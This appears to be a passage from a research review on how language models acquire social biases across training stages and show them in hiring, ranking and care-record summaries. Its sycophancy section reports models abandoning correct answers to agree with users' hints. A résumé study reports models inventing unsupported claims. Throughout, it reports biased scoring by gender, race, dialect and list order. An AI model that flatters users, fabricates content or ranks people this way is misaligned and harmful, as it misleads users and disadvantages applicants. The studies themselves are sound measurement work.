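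In practice the raw ratio has a flaw. If one model gives a junk token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in ten million, the log-ratio is 4.6, far above the score for "Freedom", although neither model would ever say it. The researchers fix this by multiplying the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With $p$ for the first model's probability and $q$ for the second's, the score is

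$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

In the example, "Freedom" now scores 0.35, "Love" scores −0.31, and the junk token scores close to zero. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". All ten received the highest scores.

They then scored the 85,517 tokens that Gemma and Llama share, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma as the first model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama as the second. "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, up to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. The score is another way of expressing the models' probabilities, so this result is not separate evidence from the comparison of those probabilities. But the method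 covers the whole vocabulary without a dictionary, and the researchers did not specify love or freedom as words to look for.

### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

To remove the differences in size and training data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the small Llama and the small Gemma, with identical data and settings. They used either about 77,000 preference pairs from one collection or 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 from another. When they tracked the 77,000-pair models through training, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third, and then stayed the same. The choice of collection made little difference to the gap, but more pairs narrowed it, and it took roughly 100,000 to bring the two models close together.

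In two cases the gap persisted. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the others after training on 106,000 pairs. Two publicly available reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

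The experiment shows that the starting model matters, but not that pretraining alone causes the bias. The researchers began with versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already post-trained, so the retraining could not separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. The evidence for pretraining is that the purely pretrained versions show a similar split. The results for one-word answers also may not hold for a care summary. The group had earlier found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but nobody tested whether a Gemma-based reward model would give a higher score to a summary that mentions Joan's choir.

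### Stances that fine-tuning sets

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion in *Value Drifts*, which tracks how each model changes over time. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models (3 to 8 billion parameters) 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during post-training. GPT-4o then estimated how far each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

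Supervised fine-tuning moved the stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the example answers. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, 72% of the relevant examples are neutral. Fine-tuning a small Llama on it raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. In Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, 67% of the relevant examples are supportive. Fine-tuning the same Llama on Alpaca raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points and hardly raised the neutral share. The people who assembled these collections wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to change their stances on immigration.

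Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found that fine-tuning can shift the overall level of a bias without changing its pattern across occupations. They had Olmo 3 7B write 9,600 short stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the worker's gender. Supervised fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31 relative to the base model. The multiplier rose to 2.77 after preference training and 3.14 after a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. For an occupation where the base model wrote about women half the time, these multipliers would raise the share to about 70%, 73% and 76%. But secretaries and nurses remained the most likely to be women, and carpenters and mechanics the least.

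Simple counts of the fine-tuning data do not explain this shift. Words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7%, and the examples that mentioned the 15 occupations mostly associated them with men. Part of the first jump may come from the test, because the base model had to continue a first-person description while the later versions received an instruction. *How far can bias go?* (2024) had traced the imbalance to the corpus of an older Olmo model and found that the model's output exaggerated it.

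Most of this work uses small models, but *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, published in 2026 by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team gave the pretrained versions only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and compared them with the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The two versions did about equally well on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The team warns that this may not hold for other models or for later versions of Gemini. Because both versions shared the same pretraining and fine-tuning, the comparison also can't show which of those stages mattered more.

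### When preference training makes a difference

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their fine-tuned models on two popular sets of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They report that stances barely moved, which is true of most of their results but a little too strong for some. With one training method, UltraFeedback made answers 27 points more supportive on climate change and 18 points more on immigration. The immigration shift was larger than the one Alpaca had produced.

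Their explanation is that these pairs contain little disagreement about values. The better and worse answers usually take the same position and differ in length, tone or style, so learning to prefer one does little to change a model's position. To test this, the researchers generated answer pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. With these pairs, the effect depended heavily on the training method. Direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model from the pairs without a separate reward model, made a small Llama model 53 points more supportive of immigration when the pairs favoured support. When they favoured opposition, it moved the model only partway towards opposition. A method that strongly penalises departures from the starting model left its stance almost unchanged in both cases.

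*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a case where ordinary preference data did have a clear effect. In the test, a user says that a coin flip will decide whether the model gets a harmless or a harmful task, and the message stops just before the result. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails equal probability, but many post-trained models give more to the side that leads to the harmless task. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct did not do this after supervised fine-tuning but did after preference training. A related Olmo model, trained to reason at length, went through the same stages and never showed this pattern. The preference pairs for the first model compared chat answers, while those for the second compared the quality of reasoning. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation, since preference training had an effect where the pairs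 concerned how an assistant should behave.

A related fault is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training on human preferences can increase it. They show that the direction of change depends on whether agreeing answers get higher rewards on average, among the answers that the starting model already gives. The formula for reward training shows why. If the starting model agrees with the user in a share $p$ of its answers, and agreeing answers score $\Delta$ higher on average, then for small $\beta$ training changes that share by about

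$$\beta\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

With $\beta$ and $\Delta$ both at 0.5, a model that agrees 20% of the time will rise to about 24%, while one that agrees 2% of the time will gain only about half a percentage point. Both stages contribute, since earlier training sets $p$ and the preference data sets $\Delta$.

Such a gap in the rewards can come from raters who slightly favour agreement, or from the reward model itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features that bias preference models correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices but at −0.12 with people's, so the models favoured features that people, if anything, mildly disliked.

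Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, give the clearest evidence that post-training can introduce a fault the base model barely had. They gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, or an irrelevant fact, and counted how often a model that had known the right answer switched to the wrong one. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times and the post-trained version about 5,950 times. Gemma, Mistral and OLMo showed similar jumps. A base model that knows fewer answers has fewer chances to switch, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Qwen was the exception, as its base version switched 5,580 times, more often than its post-trained version.

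### Dialect penalties at every point of measurement

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) is the fullest defence of the view that every stage contributes to the bias. Elle compared texts in standard American English with versions of the same texts in African American Language and looked for differences at each step from raw text to final answer.

The earliest step is the *tokeniser*, the program that cuts text into tokens. It can keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three pieces. Texts in African American Language used on average 0.07 more tokens per word. To test whether this causes later problems, Elle had nine models read paired reasoning questions one character at a time, so that both dialects were cut up in the same way. The accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four. A simple classifier could still identify the dialect from a model's internal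 state at least 86% of the time. The way text is cut up when a model reads it is therefore not the main cause.

For pretraining, Elle looked at *gradients*, the adjustments to a model's weights that would help it predict a particular text better. If a model learned the same thing from the same content in either dialect, the two gradients should be similar. The average similarity between these gradients was 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated texts in standard English. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters from a standard text had about the same effect as changing the dialect (0.36). On average, the models also predicted every dialect version less well than the standard one.

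This is weaker evidence about pretraining than it first appears. The gradient depends on predicting the exact words, so different spelling and grammar will change it even if the model understands both texts perfectly. The unrelated standard texts came from the same benchmark and probably share much of its formal phrasing. Elle also measured finished base models rather than a model during pretraining.

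The direction of the reward models' dialect bias depended on the test. Elle had ten of them score the same correct answer to the same question, with the question written in either standard English or African American Language. Eight showed a significant average preference, but they favoured standard English for algorithm questions and African American Language for logic and planning. All the effects were small. When Elle submitted single tokens with no context, those found only in African American Language texts scored higher than those found only in standard English texts, the opposite of the result for algorithm questions.

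Elle finds a difference at every stage and concludes that the penalty accumulates at each one, but one early cause could produce all the later differences. The study trained no models, and Elle acknowledges that it cannot identify where the disparities enter.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Itzhak et al. and Christian et al. compare different models after similar training, and find that the starting model explains much of the difference. Bhatia et al. and Gupta et al. compare a model with its own earlier versions, and find that post-training causes large changes. Both findings can hold for the same model. T5's belief bias rose from zero to 0.50 during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning produced the change. Most versions of OLMo moved in the opposite direction regardless of the data they were given, so the base model determined the direction.

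The studies also measure very different things, which leaves open how far any of their answers applies to the others' subjects.

| Study | What it measured | What varied | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahia and colleagues | Preference for stereotyped sentences | Training stage, corpus, random seed | 13 billion parameters |
| Itzhak and colleagues | 32 cognitive biases | Base model, fine-tuning data | 11 billion |
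| Christian and colleagues | Scores for single words | Base model, preference data | 70 billion, but 3 billion for retraining |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Stances on contested topics | Fine-tuning and preference data, method | 8 billion |
| Gupta and colleagues | Right answers lost to misleading hints | Base or post-trained version | 9 billion |
| Elle | Differences between dialects | Dialect of the text, tokenisation | 70 billion, but 12 billion for gradients |

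The results roughly suggest that associations between words, such as stereotypes about jobs, form early and mostly survive later training. Ways of responding to a user, such as staying neutral on immigration or giving in to a hint, change a lot in post-training. If so, "copes" in Joan's summary more likely comes from pretraining, and the omission of the choir could come from example summaries in post-training that list only diagnoses. Both are guesses from similar cases, since none of these studies had a model summarise a case file or rank applicants.

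The stages are also becoming harder to tell apart. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, which may be why its base version is so easily swayed by hints. Olmo 3's developers chose web pages partly by their resemblance to conversations with ChatGPT. When a post-trained model has written or filtered pretraining text, or developers have chosen text that resembles conversations with one, a bias in the base model may have started in that other model's post-training.

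## What happens when models score or rank people?

Hiring is the best-studied case, because researchers can show a model thousands of invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and count which ones it selects. Their findings conflict. Some models favour women, others favour men, and some seem to favour neither until researchers break the results down by occupation.

### The same résumé under different names

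In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested embedding models, which convert documents into lists of numbers so that software can match résumés to job adverts. According to Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), the models favoured names associated with white people and disadvantaged Black men. This early result suggested that models simply repeat employers' prejudices. But embedding models do not answer questions, and experiments on models that do have produced different results.

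An, Huang and colleagues describe in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) how they had five chat models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned education, experience and skills at random and chose names that signal a gender and a race, so any systematic difference between groups must come from the names. The models, which newer versions have since replaced, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3 70B.

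All five models gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points above white men, white women 0.22 above, and Black men 0.30 below. A test of race alone would have missed most of this, because Black names raised women's scores by about 0.16 points and lowered men's by 0.30. With equal numbers of women and men, the average racial gap would be less than a tenth of a point.

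Differences of a fraction of a point on a 100-point scale can affect who advances, because employers use cut-offs and many applicants score close to them. About 35% of the résumés scored 80 or more. If an employer advanced only those, GPT-3.5's scores would raise a Black woman's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points, compared with a white man's, and lower a Black man's by 1.4.

Rozado asked 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to choose between two CVs instead of scoring them. Each model saw a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. Over 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the CV with the woman's name 56.9% of the time.

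All 22 models leaned that way, and so did the totals for all 70 professions, although the lean for carpenters was too small to be statistically significant. The lean was no smaller in larger models or in models that reason at length before answering. Other language models had written the CVs, which were similar in quality, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when one real applicant is clearly better than another.

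### An average of zero can hide two gaps

*Automating Inequality?*, a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, found almost no gender gap on average but clear gaps in particular occupations. The researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random in the prompt, and then had models assess the applicants (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026). The six were fairly recent: OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 (Antipov, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, 2026). Few other hiring experiments have tested such recent systems.

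In occupations where women hold no more than a tenth of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. Where women hold over 80% of the jobs, they scored higher by about the same amount. In a simulated first round of screening, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, concludes in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

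The gap appeared in both the models' writing and their scoring. When the models wrote résumés for women, they put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely earn anyone a promotion. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could identify the applicant's gender from the wording 81% of the time. The models also scored the same document differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender. Adding details of the applicant's education and experience made the wording more similar, but Antipov reports that the scoring bias remained.

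The same thing can happen with real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made through the company pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a classifier, not a language model, compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees in the role. The study is relevant here because it covers real decisions at 156 employers and the applicants' names and résumés played no part in the scores.

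American regulators look for *adverse impact*, which in practice means that one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all jobs, the classifiers recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and 26% of all applications from Black people went to those positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* estimates that equal selection rates would have sent 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian people to the next stage.

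Gender results become easier to compare if the average gap and the pattern across occupations have separate symbols. Let $g_j$ be women's advantage in occupation $j$, $s_j$ the share of its workers who are women, and $\bar{s}$ the average share. As a rough description,

$$g_j = a + b\,(s_j - \bar{s})$$

The term $a$ is women's average advantage across all occupations, and $b$ measures how closely the model follows existing job patterns. In *Automating Inequality?*, $a$ is close to zero and $b$ is positive. The models Rozado tested also followed job patterns, with a correlation of 0.48 between how often they chose women and women's share of the profession. But their $a$ was so large that they favored women even among carpenters.

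In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked six open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether to interview Mr. X or Ms. X, described only as equally qualified, for each of 332,044 real adverts from an Indian government job site. Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time, Llama 3.1 41% and Gemma 87.3%. Despite these differences in overall rates, the models tended to choose men for construction and women for personal care. Llama 3.1 was also more likely to choose the man if an advert mentioned night shifts or frequent travel.

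The researchers then adjusted each model's threshold until it chose women for exactly half the jobs, which amounts to setting $a$ to zero. The models still tended to recommend men and women for different occupations. Between 21% and 38% of one sex's recommendations would have had to change occupation to give men and women the same spread. Five of the six models also recommended women for jobs with lower advertised pay, from roughly 9% less with Llama 3.1 to 57% less with Ministral. The sixth, Llama 3, recommended women for jobs that paid about 16% more.

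Carrasco Farré thinks that cancellation between occupations explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It can explain why some found nothing, but not why Rozado's 22 models preferred women in every profession or why Ministral almost never did, since those are differences in $a$. Similarly, in the stories about workers in the last section, post-training changed $a$ but not the pattern across occupations. An and colleagues' result is a partial exception, since the advantage they found for women persisted in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

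### Why the direction changes

Newer models may have the opposite bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested this with 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,007 real American adverts for entry-level jobs and built pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. They then asked the models for a one-word yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

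GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the candidate with the white-sounding name, and in 443 only the one with the Black-sounding name, a net gap of 2.12 percentage points. That is a little more than the 1.6 points economists found among human recruiters at 108 large companies. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and none significantly favoured white-sounding names. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, but ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, and the other two showed no clear gap.

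Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutral and has since brought some of them back, as in OpenAI's line from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini, the last of which showed no significant race or gender gap. This is plausible, but the evidence for a change between generations depends on one old model, and developers also changed their pretraining data over the same years. Release date can't be the whole explanation either. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest preference for Black names of any model, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had none.

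A harder problem for the generational explanation is that GPT-3.5 favoured men in this experiment but women in An and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different questions, as the table shows.

| Study | Task | Signal of gender | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Score one résumé from 0 to 100 | Name | Women, with all five models |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choose Mr. X or Ms. X for an advert | Title | Men with most models, women with Gemma |
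| Rozado | Choose between two CVs | Name | Women, with all 22 models |
| Rozado | Rate one CV from 1 to 10 | Name | Almost no difference |
| Gao and colleagues | Accept or reject one profile | Name | Men with GPT-3.5, women with most later models |
| *Automating Inequality?* | Score one model-written résumé | Stated gender | Whichever sex already dominates the job |

The two rows for Rozado use the same models and the same CVs. When the models rated the CVs one at a time, women's average advantage was negligible (Cohen's *d* of 0.09), and no individual model showed a significant gap. The models clearly preferred women when they had to choose between CVs, probably because choosing forces a model to break ties. Suppose a model picks the better CV whenever it can tell which is better, and picks the woman whenever it can't. It would choose women 56.9% of the time if it found only 14% of the pairs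 too close to call. The two CVs in those pairs would mostly get equal scores on a ten-point scale.

A model's bias can depend on how it is asked to judge people. In *Need or Reputation?*, preferences appeared only under scarcity. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) gave models tweets with the same intended meaning in standard American English and African American English, and asked them to rate the author's traits. The bias grew when the models were given both versions together. An audit that scores applicants one at a time may therefore miss bias that appears when an employer uses the same system to rank them.

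Whether a study finds that a model favours women can also depend on whether it measures hiring or pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and rated her as more qualified, yet recommended paying her less. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found that, across 6,000 questions that stated the person's gender, models advised men to ask for an average of $2,408 more than equivalent women. In *Automating Inequality?*, the models' pay recommendations were 1.6% lower for women, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000.

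How the model learns a person's gender has a smaller effect. Adding a line to each CV that stated the candidate's gender raised Rozado's figure for women from 56.9% to 58.9%. Listing pronouns after a name helped both men and women, and candidates with pronouns won 53% of the time against those without. But changing how gender is conveyed can occasionally reverse a result. When *Automating Inequality?* replaced the stated gender with a name, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap, while GPT 5.4 suggested higher pay for them.

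Instructions can greatly change how often the same model, asked the same question, chooses a woman over a man. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama 3.1 to act as a recruiter with a particular personality. A disagreeable recruiter chose the woman 11% of the time, and one who was very open to experience chose her more than 95% of the time. Because one post-trained model can lean strongly either way, it is hard to attribute a lean in either direction to post-training. The occupational pattern has the best support as something models learn from text, because it appears across different models, countries and tasks. The overall lean towards men or women seems to depend on the model and the prompt together, and nobody has yet varied both systematically in a single experiment.

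### Access, dialect and blame

The larger models also sometimes reverse a human bias outside hiring. AlDahoul and colleagues based their academic-favours experiment, described earlier, on a study of real academics, who were less likely to send a paywalled article to someone with a Nigerian or Pakistani name than to someone with a German one. In the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the requester from the Global South in 87% of decisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 81% and GPT-4o in 75%, compared with 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for Gemma 3n. An academic who let one of the large models answer such emails might, without noticing, replace a bias against requesters from the Global South with a bias in their favour.

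The models also chose between an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor, all from the same country. GPT-4o picked the PhD candidate in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions. Claude usually did the same for articles and datasets, but when the request was for the professor's own CV, it picked the tenured professor 73% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemma never picked the undergraduate.

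The models' reasons for choosing PhD candidates mostly concerned need, while their reasons for choosing professors mostly concerned reputation and accountability. The models wrote these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not describe what produced the choices. Still, a fact-checker could not find an error in any of this. An undergraduate whose university cannot afford the journal would probably weigh need and standing differently from GPT-4o, which chose so consistently that it would pass her over almost every time. Only Claude declined to choose with any regularity. It picked neither person in 3.3% of the choices between countries, usually on the ground that choosing by nationality would be discrimination.

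Dialect can influence a model's judgement even when nobody mentions who the writer is. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), cited by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, found that models recommend speakers of African American English for less prestigious jobs. That finding doesn't show whether the models respond to race or to the dialect's low prestige. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University designed an experiment to separate the two, described in Dal News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). They added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which are spoken in the same country but differ greatly in prestige.

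They wrote 260 sets of sentences that had the same meaning in all four varieties, and had ten open models judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They measured how strongly each model associated the writer with words such as "reliable" or "shady". Across more than half a million scores, the models attached different stereotypes to different dialects. Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect because the meaning is constant. That holds if the versions are equally formal, which is difficult to arrange because people use Pidgin mostly in speech. Whether dialect or formality caused the difference may not matter much to an applicant, since a landlord's software would be reading her ordinary writing either way.

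There is less evidence about how models assign blame. Rozado cites 2024 work by Levy and colleagues in which models that had to take sides in relationship conflicts tended to favour people with female or gender-neutral names over those with male names. This fits the preference for women in most of the hiring experiments, but judging who is at fault is different from judging who deserves a job, so the two preferences may have different causes.

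### A preference for text that models write

A model's judgement also depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the application. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two recruitment platforms published in July 2026, found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. The platforms also gave the same CV different scores on different attempts, so part of any single comparison is noise. Slotnisky (2026), in *El nuevo sesgo de la IA*, reports on a study which found that AI tools that filter applicants tend to pick CVs that the same tool generated.

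Familiarity is a likely cause of models' preference for their own writing. A language model writes by choosing words it rates as probable, so it predicts its own text well. If its scores partly depend on how predictable the wording is, it will overrate its own prose and that of similar models. Post-training could add to the effect, because developers train models to write in the style that raters reward and then use models with the same training as judges. The web filters that preferred Wikipedia's style had a related weakness.

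When an employer's model favors writing in its own style, it disadvantages people who write their own applications, either on principle or because they don't know that others use models. It also disadvantages people who use a different tool from the employer's, and applicants have no way of finding out which one the employer uses. Getting help from a model can also hurt some applicants. A woman applying for an engineering job might gain from the familiar style but lose from the model's tendency to describe women as helpful colleagues.

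*Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026) simulated what happens when all applicants use language models to rewrite their résumés. Three open models tailored real résumés from before ChatGPT to real job adverts, and a program then ranked the résumés by their similarity to the advert, as a stand-in for automated screening. After one round of rewriting, more than half of the top five in a pool of 20 had lost their places. Choosing five applicants at random would replace 75% of the top five on average.

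A check of every rewritten sentence against the original résumé flagged between 37% and 74% as unsupported. Removing or replacing that content undid nearly all of the apparent improvement in fit, which suggests that the higher scores came mostly from invention and that an applicant who refused to exaggerate would rank lower. Even then, more than a third of the original top five were still displaced, so rewording alone had changed who got seen. Similarity to an advert is not a good measure of ability, so the original top five may not have been the best candidates, but the applicants who replaced them were no better qualified than before.

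### Bias that needs no biased text

Models can also be unfair in ways that don't come from what people wrote about a group. The 22 models Rozado tested chose the first CV in the prompt 63.5% of the time, a much bigger effect than that of gender, and 21 of them leaned this way. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time. If a council asked one of these models to choose between Joan's file and Peter's, the order of the files could affect the choice more than the candidates' gender.

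The small models in AlDahoul and colleagues' experiment favoured the first person listed more strongly. Llama chose that person in 95% of the prompts that put the Global North first. Across all the models, undergraduates were chosen 355 times, and they were listed first in 353 of those cases. Models may well have learned to favour the first option from text in which writers list the best option first, which wouldn't require any writer to hold a view about undergraduates. Researchers cancel the effect by running every pair in both orders. The effect remains when an employer runs each comparison only once, and if the software lists applicants alphabetically, the same people will benefit every time.

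A model can also form a new stereotype while it works. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago used a hiring game that psychologists had devised for people. The player assigns members of invented groups to jobs and learns how each hire turned out. All the groups are equally good at every job, and no training text can have described them because they are invented. The models still came to give particular jobs to particular groups. They separated the groups by job more than human players did, and the effect was stronger in newer and larger models.

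The cause is a strategy that looks reasonable. Suppose people from either of two groups succeed at a job nine times in ten. A manager tries one person from each, and by bad luck the first group's candidate fails. From then on, she hires only from the second group. Nine in ten of those hires work out, so she has no reason to change, and she never collects the evidence that would correct her first impression. This can happen even if she starts with no prejudice, because she is too unwilling to try the first group again.

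Real employers' records have the same gap, because they show how hired workers performed but nothing about rejected applicants. An agent that keeps notes on past decisions and consults them to make new ones could end up sorting people in the same way, no matter how carefully its developers cleaned the pretraining data. Wu and colleagues tried several remedies, and explicitly rewarding the models for exploring reduced the sorting most reliably.

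An applicant rejected by one employer's system can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if the other employers use the same system. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that applicants would need to send 25 applications, instead of 10, to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below one in a thousand. In the field experiment with 108 large companies, by contrast, human recruiters were prejudiced, but the pattern of rejections was what independent decisions would produce, so being rejected by one recruiter did not lower an applicant's chances with the next.

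## What is lost or softened when models summarise?

An auditor can compare the scores a model gives applicants, but a summary is only prose. Every summary also drops most of its source, so researchers first have to decide which losses count as bias. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025), which tests how well models keep information about age groups when they summarise medical research, uses a definition from Steen and Markert, under which an unbiased summariser represents the relevant content faithfully and completely. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as relevant, as with Joan's choir.

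### Four ways to change a text

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) had models summarise English social-care records twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's. In some pairs, one summary omits facts that the other includes. BART, a 2019 model, wrote that a man with dementia had made new friends in his new home and enjoyed singing, but left both facts out of the woman's summary.

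Wording can also become softer or harsher. Google's Gemma wrote that a man was "unable to receive chemotherapy", but that chemotherapy was "not recommended" for a woman. T5, another 2019 model, described a man as reluctant to accept cream for a rash, but wrote that the woman "refuses care" and was abusive. Two summaries that could both be accurate can also differ in emphasis. Gemma introduced an 84-year-old man as living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and the matching woman as independent "despite her limitations".

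A model can also change the stance of a source that expresses an opinion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked models to improve social media posts while keeping their meaning. One post mocked alarm about cracking ice and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, but the improved version ended with #ClimateAction.

These changes overlap. A man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications", which is both softer and less informative.

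### The same care record for a man and a woman

Rickman began with the records of 3,046 older people in one London borough and took the passages of 200 to 500 words in which a social worker describes the person's needs. Rickman removed near-duplicates and passages that would be implausible if the person's gender were changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Rickman then used Llama 3 to correct the spelling and rewrite each passage for the other sex. A program discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length. This left 617 records, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The average age of the people described was 82.5.

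Four models summarised both versions: Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, both from 2024, and the older BART and T5. Each did so at six length settings. That makes 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (The university's press release, LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), gives the number of pairs as 29,616, but the paper's own arithmetic shows that this is the number of single summaries.)

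Rickman compared the summaries in three ways. Two sentiment programs scored how positive each sentence was. Rickman had first tried three such programs on the swapped records themselves, and rejected one because it scored identical text differently for men and women. Next came counts of words from lists about physical health, mental health, appearance and subjective judgement. Finally, Rickman compared how often each individual word appeared, using a regression of this form:

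$$\log E[\text{count}] = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{male} + \text{length setting} + \text{record}$$

Here $e^{\beta_1}$ is the ratio of the word's use in men's summaries to its use in women's. For "complex" in Gemma's summaries, $\beta_1$ was 0.46, so the word was about 1.6 times as common for men. A word counted as different only if the gap was significant in both the regression and a separate test on the total counts, with the second test corrected for the large number of words tested.

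| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective judgement | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical-health words and 8% more mental-health words for men than for women, and both sentiment programs scored its summaries of women as more positive. Gemma also wrote "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times against 105, and "disabled" 18 times against once. It used "despite" more often for women, 753 times against 478 for men. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. BART and T5 showed some differences, mostly in which facts they included.

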